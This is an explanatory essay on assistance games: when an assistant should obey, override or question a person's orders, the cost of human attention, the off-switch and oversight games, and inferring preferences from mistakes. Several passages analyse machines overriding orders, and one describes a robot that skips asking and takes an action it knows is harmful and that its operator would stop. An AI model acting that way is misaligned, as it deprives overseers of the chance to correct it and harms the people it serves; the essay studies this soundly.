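| In the limit | 100% | 2 | 100% | 4 |

The less accurate person gains less from the app until the 17th order and more from then on. Someone who will make a decision only a few times may therefore get little from a machine that learns this way, even if they often choose wrongly. A person who picks at random loses the most through mistakes but gains nothing from the app even in the long run, because it can't learn anything from their orders.

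Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the person's weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, and drew new features for all ten actions from the same distribution in every round. The simulated person was noisily rational with β = 2, which means picking the better of two actions about 73% of the time when they differ in value by 2, and about 92% of the time when they differ by 5. The machine's advantage was positive and rose towards the maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were optimal. When they made the person noisier, the advantage levelled off at a higher value but took longer to do so.

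A noisier person can be easier to learn from. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and gave the machine the correct model of each bias. For all but one bias, the machine learned more at some level of the bias than it did from a perfectly rational person. Mistakes can reveal how strongly someone feels. A person who prefers tea to coffee and never errs takes tea every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. A noisily rational person might take tea 55% of the time if the preference is slight and 95% if it is strong, which helps a machine decide whether tea is worth a longer walk. The slower learning that Milli and colleagues describe is therefore an effect of heavy noise, and a small amount may help.

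### The first order

Exact updating often takes too much computation, so Milli and colleagues also study machines that need less. The one in their simulation uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. This estimate doesn't use any prior belief about what people tend to want.

After only one order, this estimate doesn't exist, because larger weights can always make the order more probable. Scaling up all the weights equally widens the differences in value between the options, so a noisily rational person becomes more likely to pick the best one. Milli and colleagues solve this by capping the size of the weights. Their Theorem 4 shows that, with a large enough cap, the machine obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It therefore obeys the first order if any other machine that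 acts on an estimate of the weights would.

The exception is an order that makes no sense under any weights the machine can represent. Suppose a heating system offers 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and its only feature is the temperature. A positive weight makes 22 best and a negative weight makes 18 best. No weight makes 20 the single best choice, so the machine would not follow an order for 20, even though many people want that temperature. This problem comes from the machine's list of features, and a later section discusses it.

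The best machine of Theorem 1 may refuse even a sensible first order, because its prior can outweigh the order, as it did when nine in ten customers preferred route A. Milli and colleagues favour maximum likelihood partly because it gives people the benefit of the doubt at the start, when the machine knows least about them. But if the prior is sound, ignoring it makes the first choice worse on average. In the route example, obeying the first order is right 80% of the time and always taking route A is right 90% of the time, so ignoring the prior loses an average of 1 unit on that trip. A designer can also make any of these machines obey every order for a fixed number of rounds before it starts correcting, which delays the advantage but does not reduce its eventual size.

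### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Psychologists were using a person's record to improve on that person's judgement decades before this model. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged from personality-test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, this formula matched the diagnoses better than the clinician had. The average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31, but the gain also appeared on new cases. Formulas fitted to about 123 patients beat their clinicians on the remaining patients 79% of the time.

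Goldberg attributed the gain to consistency. A clinician who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, and the formula removes that variation. One result supports this explanation. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians and fitted a formula to the average, the formula did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

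The result has held up fairly well across fields. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that formulas of this kind beat the people they imitated in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. This is consistent with worse judges having more to gain, although they found no clear evidence that expertise caused the difference. In all these tasks, the right answer was a fact about the world or an outside standard, such as a diagnosis or a stock price. The results therefore support the claim that a machine can filter out a person's random errors, but they don't test whether it can work out what the person wants.

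If a person makes the right choice, A, 80% of the time and chooses B the other 20%, an app that learns from those choices can do better by always choosing A. If it copied the person's proportions, it would also be right only 80% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for generative models, which learn to reproduce the patterns in their training data. When the data come from one expert who sometimes acts at random, a model does better than the expert if it sticks closely to its most probable output, but not if it samples in the same proportions as the data. To test the idea with several experts, they trained models on chess games between weak players. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not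 surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in its data.

All of these gains depend on errors that differ from one occasion to the next. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that, for generative models, the errors must be uncorrelated. If someone chooses the worse route every day because they misread the same road sign, the errors never cancel, and a machine that assumes errors are independent will become increasingly confident in the wrong route.

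### When the person is still finding out what is good

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they want, whereas the people discussed so far knew from the start and only made mistakes when choosing. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial and error. It has several options, called arms, each with an unknown average payoff. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm in each round, the machine pulls that arm or another one, and only the person sees the payoff. Regret is the total amount lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

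Chan and colleagues first consider a person who already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, but sometimes slips at random. If the machine always pulls the arm the person has suggested most often, its total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. In the route example, their formula gives an upper bound of 50 on the machine's expected total loss, which is actually about 9. A driver without the machine loses 2 a day on average, so their expected total loss passes 9 on the fifth day.

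Counting suggestions can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose someone tries a new restaurant that is better on average than their usual place, but has an unlucky meal and from then on suggests the usual place. A machine that counts suggestions will keep choosing the usual place, so neither of them will discover the mistake, however long the record grows. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a person who always suggests whatever has worked best so far.

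The machine can solve this problem by making the person try every arm. It keeps pulling each arm, though less and less often, and otherwise pulls the one the person has suggested most often. If the person suggests the arm with the highest average payoff to date more often than any other arm, the average loss per round falls to zero. The machine never sees a payoff, but it ensures that the person has seen enough of them to make good suggestions.

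A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. A simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift repeats an arm after a payoff of 1 and switches at random after a payoff of 0. Used alone, it keeps losing at a steady rate forever. But the machine can infer the last payoff exactly from each suggestion, so it can choose as well as if it had seen every payoff. When Chan and colleagues trained a machine to assist this strategy in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without assistance.

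How well the machine chooses depends on how much the person's choices reveal. Chan and colleagues prove that to find the best of four arms with at most a 10% chance of error, the machine needs the person's choices to carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which arm is best. Across a dozen simulated strategies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the first five choices carried more information (a correlation of −0.82).

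The benefit depends heavily on whether the machine knows how the person learns. For a learner who picks the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, a machine trained on that strategy raised the total payoff by 2.1 compared with the learner acting alone. A machine trained to assume that the learner already knew the best arm lowered it by 4.0. All the learners in these experiments were simple programs, which Chan and colleagues name as a significant limitation.

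A machine that sees only a person's choices learns more slowly than one that sees how much the person enjoys each option. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that recommends one item at a time to a user who is still learning, and that sees only whether the user accepts. The user rejects an item only when another is clearly better. To cut its chance of settling on the wrong item from 1% to 0.1%, the system needs about ten times as many recommendations, compared with about one and a half times as many if it could see how much the user enjoyed each item. Yao and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this gap. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) obtains guarantees for a related system that offers two items at a time and sees which one the user takes.

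### Guarantees for learning together

In the models above, the machine adapts to a person whose way of choosing is fixed. The person could also adapt to the machine, for instance by choosing in ways the machine has learned to interpret. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both sides of such a repeated game. Only the person knows what they want, which may change every round. The person acts, the machine responds, and both then see the payoff. Because the machine sees the payoff, it has more to learn from than in the model of Milli and colleagues, where it sees only orders.

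The person and the machine must find a good pair of strategies without planning together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose a solution in which the person's algorithm rarely changes strategy and the machine's algorithm adapts quickly when the person's strategy changes. The machine runs a separate learning process for each action the person might take, so it gradually learns the best response to each.

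The pair reaches the 63% guarantee described earlier gradually. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that guarantee grows at most like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. Halving the upper bound on this average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the machine agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new strategy through a sequence of actions, the total shortfall grows only like √T, and halving the average takes about 4 times as many rounds.

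The figure of 63%, or 1 − 1/e, comes from a limit on computation. Suppose the person has a panel of buttons, and the machine has a long list of possible responses, each of which satisfies some of the person's possible wishes. The problem of choosing one response for each button to satisfy as many wishes as possible is called maximum coverage. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best solution is computationally intractable for large problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that assistance games contain this problem. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

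The guarantee also requires that the person's wants do not change in response to what the pair does. If an adversary could choose each new want after seeing the earlier rounds, any pair of learning algorithms would lose steadily in some games. With three possible wants and two actions for the person, the loss averages at least a sixth of the maximum payoff per round.

This result guarantees 63% of the best joint payoff, which does not ensure that the person does better than alone, because their own choices might already earn 80%. Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues does give that assurance in every round, but it assumes that the machine can compute its beliefs exactly and has the right model of the person. A worst-case limit is also a poor guide to typical games. *AssistanceZero* trains assistants to help build structures in the video game Minecraft, where there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals,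 too many to consider one by one. On structures not seen in training, its assistants helped a simulated builder more than assistants trained with a carefully tuned standard method did.

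## When the advantage holds at any cost of deciding

The guarantees of Milli and colleagues compare what a machine does with what the person ordered, but leave out the attention that giving the order takes. When that attention is counted, a machine can help both by choosing better than the person in some cases and by sparing the person some decisions. A few lines of algebra show how these benefits combine, and when the total stays positive however much attention deciding takes.

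### The gain from asking selectively

Sort decisions into kinds of case that the machine can tell apart, and call the kind x. Let m(x) be the average value of the machine's best action in cases of kind x if it doesn't ask. Let h(x) be the average value of what the person decides in those cases, before subtracting the cost of deciding. The person alone gets:

E[h(x)] − c

An assistant can act by itself where m(x) exceeds h(x) − c and leave the decision to the person everywhere else. It gets:

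E[max(m(x), h(x) − c)]

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from having the assistant:

gain = E[max(m(x) − h(x) + c, 0)]

When the assistant leaves a decision to the person, the outcome and the attention spent are the same as without it, so there is no gain. When it takes over, the gain is the attention saved, c, plus the difference in quality, m(x) − h(x), which may be negative. The assistant takes over only if this sum is positive, so the overall gain is never negative. The overall gain also never falls as c rises, because a higher c means more attention saved in every case the assistant handles alone.

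At c = 0 the gain is E[max(m(x) − h(x), 0)], which is positive exactly when the machine does better than the person in some kind of case that it can recognise and that sometimes occurs. The gain never falls as c rises, so it is then positive at every c. If the person does at least as well as the machine in every kind of case, the gain is zero at c = 0, and the assistant helps only once c exceeds the smallest gap h(x) − m(x). A person who never errs and has all the machine's information always does at least as well, so they benefit only by saving attention.

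The machine has to identify the cases in which it is more accurate than the person, and good average accuracy is not enough. Suppose one machine has a noisy signal about the subscription that is right 70% of the time in every case. Another learns the truth in 25% of cases and otherwise guesses that the person wants to cancel, which is right 60% of the time. Both are right in 70% of cases overall, and either would earn 3 by acting alone. But the machine with the noisy signal is always less accurate than a person who is right 90% of the time, so it doesn't help until c passes about 1.2. The other machine can identify the cases in which it has learned the truth, so it adds 0.25 even when c is zero.

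### A machine that sometimes learns the answer

The person in the earlier example errs 10% of the time and earns 5 − c alone. Suppose that in 20% of cases, good and bad alike, the machine can read a usage log that settles whether cancelling is right. In those cases it earns 6 on average. In the other 80% it has only the original odds, and its best guess earns 2 on average.

When the log settles the matter, the machine does better than the person by 1 and also saves c. When it doesn't, acting without asking would save c but do worse by 3, so the machine asks as long as c is below 3. The log settles the matter with probability 0.2, so the gain is 0.2 × (1 + c) = 0.2 + 0.2c for c up to 3. Above 3, the machine never asks, and the gain is c − 2.2.

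A person who never makes mistakes earns 6 − c alone. The log then gives the machine no advantage in quality, and the gain is 0.2c for c up to 4, which is zero when attention is free.

Now suppose the person decides every case and the machine corrects the decision afterwards. The cost of deciding, c, is the same with or without the machine, so it cancels out. The machine changes a decision only when the log is decisive and the person is wrong, which happens in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. Each correction is worth 10, so the average gain is 0.2 per case, whatever c is. The autonomy advantage of Milli and colleagues is of this type, so their guarantee holds at any cost of deciding, as long as giving an order takes the same attention as deciding alone.

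Correction saves the person no attention, but it lets the machine use the person's decision as evidence. The formula above leaves this out because it assigns each kind of case to whoever does better on average. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a predictor that combines an expert's input with the machine's own signal is more accurate than a system that assigns each case entirely to one or the other. The gain from selective asking is therefore a lower bound on what a machine could gain by weighing the person's answer.

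### A person who may also act without thinking

At high values of c, this baseline is unfair to the person. At c = 5, someone who deliberates about every subscription earns nothing on average. Most people in that position would stop deliberating and do whatever usually works. If their estimate of the odds is as good as the machine's, they can cancel without deliberating and earn 2.

The person alone then gets the larger of 5 − c and 2. Up to c = 3 they deliberate as before, and the gain is still 0.2 + 0.2c. Above c = 3 they cancel without thinking and get 2, while the assistant earns 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, so the gain stays at 0.8. This gain comes from the log, which gives the assistant perfect information, worth 4, a fifth of the time.

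| Gain from the assistant | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person errs 10%, machine asks selectively | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Person errs 10%, machine corrects afterwards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Person never errs, machine asks selectively | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Person errs 10% but may skip deliberation, machine asks selectively | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A person's quick choice may also be better than the assistant's guess. Suppose a hunch has no cost of deciding and is right 70% of the time, which makes it worth 3. If c is 3 or more, an assistant that considers only its own best guess and a full deliberation earns 2.8, so the person would do better without it. An assistant that can also let the hunch stand earns 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The gain is sure never to be negative only if the assistant can fall back on whatever the person would have done without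 it, including a quick choice.

### What the result assumes

The algebra is hard to dispute, but it is of little use for judging real assistants unless its inputs are right. In particular, the machine must be calibrated, meaning that m(x) is the value it actually achieves. A machine that treats the log as decisive when the log is right only 85% of the time loses 0.1 on average by correcting the person, for every value of c.

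Second, the person's own decisions must be as good with the assistant as without it. This condition fails if people try less hard when a machine checks their decisions. Being asked can also make a person's answer worse, as when a passenger in a self-driving car is suddenly asked what to do.

Third, correction must be free. If the person has to read a notice about each correction, at a cost of 1, the gain from correcting afterwards drops from 0.2 to 0.02 × (10 − 1) = 0.18. The loss is small because corrections are rare. If the machine required the person to confirm every decision, a cost of only 0.2 per confirmation would cancel the whole gain.

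Selective asking depends on a similar condition, namely that answering a question costs no more than deciding unprompted. Suppose each interruption adds 0.5 to the cost of deciding. With c = 0, the assistant gains 0.2 from the log but loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by asking about everything else, so the person is worse off by 0.2. The assistant is then worth having only if c is above 1, unless it can leave the person to decide without interrupting them.

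### When a question is worth its cost

For a single case, the derivation implies that the assistant should ask when h(x) − m(x) is greater than the cost of asking. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that help people with continuing tasks, uses a simple version of this rule. Its robot compares the need to ask with c_ask/c_err, the cost of interrupting the person divided by the cost of acting wrongly. If a wrong action costs ten times as much as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. This threshold is right if an answer always prevents the error.

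*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) allows for answers that are useless or wrong. A simulated robot has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and must work out why before it tries again. The right repair costs 1, the wrong repair adds 10, and asking a person costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

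Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. Acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. An answer corrects a wrong diagnosis with probability 0.8 and spoils a right one with probability 0.05, so asking is worthwhile when:

10 × [0.8(1 − p) − 0.05p] > 3

The robot should ask when p, its probability of being right, is below about 0.588. At p = 0.4, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At p = 0.8, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. With a perfect answerer the limit would be 0.7, so unreliable answers shrink the range in which asking is better. The penalty for asking a question matters even more. The limit is 0.82 if the penalty is 1 and 0.24 if it is 6, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

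Pathak and Krishna then tested six open models that take images and text, with 7 to 16 billion parameters. From camera images alone, none diagnosed failed grasps more accurately than always guessing the most common cause, which was right 40% of the time. The two models they studied most closely were right about 32% of the time, so these models should have asked when a question cost less than about 5.3 and acted when it cost more. None of the six followed such a rule. Three asked in nearly every case, whether a question cost 1 or 10, while another asked in only 19–29% of cases. One model asked in 11% or 89% of cases depending on how the prompt described the decision, but how often it asked did not track the cost.

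The models' stated confidence couldn't have guided them either. One model's confidence was 50 for every failed grasp, and another's was 100 even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on accuracy measured in advance. That seems right for these models, although the tests used only 35 or 36 failures of each type and included none of the strongest current systems.

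Asking one question raised accuracy a great deal, to between 70% and 81% for the four models with usable data, which is about how often the scripted answerer was right. But the answerer used the same words as the robot's list of causes. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the answers as a bystander might put them, for example by saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. The other two barely changed. The benefit of asking therefore depends on how well the model understands the answer. If an accuracy of 54% applied to failed grasps, asking at a cost of 3 would bring the total cost to about 8.6, compared with 7.9 for acting on the model's own diagnosis.

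The robot could also read its own sensors. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp from force measurements 99% of the time, while no method that used camera images exceeded 55%. One model's accuracy rose from 31% to 51% when it received the force data as ten lines of text, at a cost of 0.5. By the same formulas, its expected cost is about 6.4 if it reads the sensors and 7.9 if it acts at once. If it asks a person, the expected cost is about 5.5 when a question costs 3 and 8.5 when a question costs 6. The model should therefore ask a person when questions have a low cost and read the sensors when they have a high one. Before having a robot ask a person for information, a designer should check whether the robot already has it in a form it can't use.

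### Answers that would change nothing

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the machine's original action after hearing the person's answer. If the original action would remain best after every possible answer, consulting has no value, however much the answers would improve the machine's predictions. The identity is a form of the classical result on the value of information, and they verified it in the proof checker Lean.

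In the subscription example, suppose a wrong cancellation loses 150 instead of 10, and the person still errs 10% of the time. Their "yes" raises the probability that cancelling is good to 93%, but the remaining 7% chance of losing 150 outweighs the likely gain of 10. The machine should therefore leave the subscription alone whatever the person says. The verdict is as informative as before, but it has no value for this decision, so it is not worth any c above zero.

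Shah and colleagues looked for the same effect in medical data. They paired a chest X-ray classifier with five radiologists, each judging five conditions on 500 images, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They then varied how bad missed cases and false alarms were assumed to be, while keeping the classifier, the radiologists and the images the same. When the two errors were equally bad, a radiologist's opinion tended to be worth more to the decision on images where it improved the classifier's prediction more (a correlation of 0.48, averaged over the 25 combinations). When false alarms were five times as bad as missed cases, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations.

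Among the cases where reader and classifier disagreed most, about 11% had no decision value when misses and false alarms were weighted equally, but 97% had none when false alarms were weighted more heavily. These figures are estimates from fitted models, and the "truth" for each image was the majority vote of the other four radiologists. Still, they are a good reason not to send cases for review simply because the machine is uncertain or the expert is likely to disagree.

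Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same principle to language models. Their system, REVOIR, simulates the answers a user might give to a question, works out what it would do after each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous questions, with a small commercial model, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications. Uncertainty about what a user means is often harmless, because the same answer may suit every likely meaning.

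In a simulated household, where an agent cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences without seeing any examples of other users. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked 11 times as many questions. With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. All the users were language models, so the saving in real people's attention has not yet been measured.

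### Asking, reviewing and waiting

Like Wang and colleagues, Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, assigns separate costs to a request and to its review. The machine incurs c_ask whenever it asks, and the team incurs c_ov only if the person then reviews the action. The choices come from *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the machine can act or ask while the person decides whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can intervene only if the machine asks and the person oversees.

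In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors may show that a bracket is failing, which the operator can't see from the floor. With a sound bracket the action is worth 430 to the operator. With a failing one it is worth −840, if the operator minds dropped loads as much as the robot fears. The robot gives this a probability b, and otherwise the operator would want the item regardless. If the robot sees a failing bracket and asks, it pays c_ask for certain and saves 840 − c_ov with probability b. It should ask when:

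b > c_ask / (840 − c_ov)

With c_ask = 100 and free review, the threshold is 100/840, or about 0.12. If review cost 340, the threshold would be 0.2. The two costs have different effects because the team incurs the review cost only when there is a harm to prevent, but incurs the asking cost even if the operator turns out not to mind. At b = 0.5, with a failing bracket in 30% of cases, asking gains the team 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per decision over never asking.

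The robot gets this benefit only if the operator understands the request as a warning. An operator who knows only that 30% of such actions are hazardous expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from letting the robot proceed, so an operator who treats the request as routine will let the load fall. A robot that expects this response saves the cost of asking and acts anyway, even though it knows that the action is harmful and that the operator would stop it if they knew this too. Tong suggests making requests credible, for instance by keeping them rare enough to be informative. The number of questions an assistant asks therefore affects h(x) as well as the total cost, because people learn what its questions usually mean.

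Operators can also learn from accidents. In the example, a hazardous pick drops or topples something 90% of the time, and a safe one never does, so one accident is enough to reveal the problem. Alternatively, the robot can make a request that it expects the operator to ignore, so that the operator takes the next one seriously. Tong finds that if b is above a slightly higher threshold, this is better than never asking, since most of the benefit comes later. The analysis doesn't establish which way of learning is better.

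Wang and colleagues also define a pairwise price of attention, which is the extra loss from delay when two tasks share a person instead of each having their own. Suppose a manager is available half the time, and two agents can do nothing more until the manager answers their questions. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 on one task and 1 on the other. The manager should answer the urgent question first, which makes the other task wait two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. A question may seem worth the minutes needed to answer it but not be worth asking once this price is included.

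Wang and colleagues built a scheduling method from these prices and tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask. They assume the person's answers are always correct and the system knows how likely each search for missing information is to succeed, so the reduction would probably be smaller in practice.

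The paper shows that a busy agent should sometimes interrupt a person more than an idle one should. An idle agent should often search its records before asking, because it loses time whether it searches or waits. An agent with other work can ask at once and keep working until the answer arrives. In one of the paper's examples, adding a unit of such work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% under the optimal policy. Counting interruptions is therefore a poor way to compare assistants.

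*Queue & AI* (2026) finds a similar threshold for people who check AI drafts. Checking one draft delays the others in the queue, and this delay determines how much the reviewer's time is worth. Reviewers should skip a draft if its risk of error is below a limit, which rises with the value of their time. Above the limit, the time they spend on a draft should grow with the logarithm of its risk, so each doubling of the risk justifies the same number of extra minutes. A longer queue can make it right to leave errors uncorrected that would be worth catching if the queue were short.

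### What a price on questions does to the off switch

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine with any doubt does best to wait for a person who never errs. This does not hold in general when waiting takes attention, because the machine should then wait only if Δ, the incentive to wait, is greater than c, the attention used per decision. If the machine is 99% sure that the person wants to cancel, Δ is 0.1. Over 1,000 such decisions, waiting would prevent losses of 100 on average and, at c = 1, take 1,000 units of attention.

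Benavoli and colleagues add such a cost to their signalling game as a penalty on every message, including the extra one needed when the machine defers. A machine with no doubt then never defers, even to a person who never errs. Without the penalty, it would be indifferent. A machine with doubts defers when the expected improvement is at least as large as the penalty. In the earlier example with μ = 2 and σ = 10, the incentive to defer was about 3.1 for a person without noise and 1.9 for a noisier one, so with a penalty of 2.5 the machine should defer only to the person without noise.

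The game also shows why c is hard to measure. A machine that learns only from comparisons between options has no absolute unit of value, so it can't determine whether a better risotto is worth five minutes of someone's time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore define the cost of a message relative to how much the person values their present option. A designer could instead include time in the comparisons, for example by offering a better result that takes longer to approve.

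Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages, but this goes too far as general advice. Leaving the cost out of the machine's payoff doesn't give people their time back, and the machine will ask about trivial things until nobody reads its questions. A machine can also act without asking for approval and still obey a person who steps in. It has good reason to obey, because by then the person has already given their attention. That means c no longer counts against listening, and the original argument for deferring to a reliable person applies again.

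This leaves a gap when the harm happens before anyone can step in. If the person would notice a bad action in time and could easily reverse it, little is lost if the assistant acts first. If the action is irreversible, the whole loss counts in favour of asking beforehand, and a small probability of a large enough loss justifies asking at almost any realistic value of c. An assistant that weighs these losses against c correctly will therefore ask about very few of its actions, and those few should include the dangerous ones. Whether they do depends on how well the assistant estimates rare losses, which is the weakness Neth identified in the off-switch game.

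### Proposals that are easy to check

The effort needed to answer a question also depends on what the machine shows the person. People can check a small step quickly and fairly reliably, but a long task contains many of them. Approving a whole plan at once takes only one request, but the person is more likely to miss something.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a design or a program, which the user accepts or rejects. Their user is noisily rational, with a penalty for changes that are hard to evaluate. If a proposal would improve the work by U and lies at distance d from its present state, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance, then:

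P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U − ρd²)/β))

ρ measures how hard the user finds it to evaluate distant changes, and β is noise, as before. The user will probably reject a good proposal if it is too far from what they already have. So a rejected proposal may be bad or just hard to check, and an assistant that always assumes it was bad will draw the wrong conclusion about what the user wants.

In the main simulation, the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches, six steps from the start, and the assistant can make five proposals. With ρ = 0.3, proposing the right end point immediately offers an improvement of 9.5 but carries a penalty of 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 for the burden of checking the change, so the user will probably refuse. Two proposals of three steps each offer improvements of 3.5 and 6 and carry a penalty of 2.7 each, so the user will probably accept both. Splitting the change this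 way reduces the total penalty from 10.8 to 5.4.

Zhu and colleagues' assistant takes this into account and plans two proposals ahead. It reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that also learned about the user but planned only one proposal ahead. An assistant that knew the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded 99% of the time, so most of the remaining failures came from having to learn them. When users could evaluate proposals more easily (ρ = 0.18), planning ahead did not help, because they would accept the distant proposals anyway.

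Zhu and colleagues also prove that users will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about their ability to evaluate changes. Nearby and very distant proposals reveal little, because anyone can check the nearby ones and everyone refuses the very distant ones. In their illustration, a proposal at distance d offers an improvement of d, with ρ = 0.5 and β = 1. The user is more likely than not to accept any proposal closer than 2, but the most informative distance is about 3, where the user accepts fewer than one proposal in five.

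In a separate test with two proposals, an assistant that used the first to learn reached the right goal 81.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for assistants that went straight for a goal. But the simulations score only the final state of the work and subtract nothing for the effort of reading proposals. The average final value rose only from about 4.5 to 4.7, so even a modest penalty for reading the extra proposals could cancel the benefit. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed, apart from the parameters it had to learn.

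## Telling a mistake from a preference

A machine that corrects people has to identify which of their choices are mistakes, and a record of choices doesn't show which ones are. In the route example, someone ordered route B on 20% of mornings, and the app learned to take route A regardless of the order. That helped because A was always the better route, so every order for B was a mistake.

Now suppose the person prefers A in dry weather and B in the rain, it rains on 20% of mornings, and they never order the wrong one. The app has no weather data, so it receives the same mixture of orders as before, reaches the same conclusion and overrides every order for B. This gives the person the right route on only 80% of mornings, when obeying would have given it to them every time. With a gap of 10 between the routes, the app calculates that its corrections gain the person an average of 2 per trip,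 but they actually lose the person 2. A longer record makes the problem worse, because every dry week increases the app's confidence in A.

An app that allowed for hidden reasons would be more careful about overriding orders. If r is the probability that an order for B has a good reason behind it, overriding that order is worth 10(1 − r) − 10r on average, which is positive only if r is below one half. The app in the example cannot represent such a reason, so its r is fixed at 0.

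### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine cannot tell a person's mistakes from their preferences by observing behaviour alone. They describe a person by a set of preferences and a "planner", which turns those preferences into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and slips. For any set of preferences, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the preferences and produce that behaviour regardless.

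Someone who orders A 80% of the time and B the rest of the time may want A and slip one time in five. They may also want B and get it wrong four times in five, or want neither and follow a habit. Watching them in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover those situations too.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior can't distinguish a preference from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so "wants A and usually gets it" is about as simple as "wants B and usually fails". Explanations in which the person has no preferences, or wants whatever they do, are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find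 reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument from reversal holds even if this conjecture is wrong.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is roughly sensible. They call these assumptions normative, because no amount of observation could supply them. Their theorem therefore rules out only a machine that recognises mistakes without such assumptions.

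### Assumptions and data that help

The noisily rational model already contains one such assumption. When a person picks A over B 80% of the time, the formula fixes only the ratio of the gap U to β, at about 1.39. A gap of 10 with a β of 7.2 and a gap of 1 with a β of 0.72 both fit. So does a gap of −10 with a β of −7.2, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. Researchers exclude that case by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption about people but does not come from the data.

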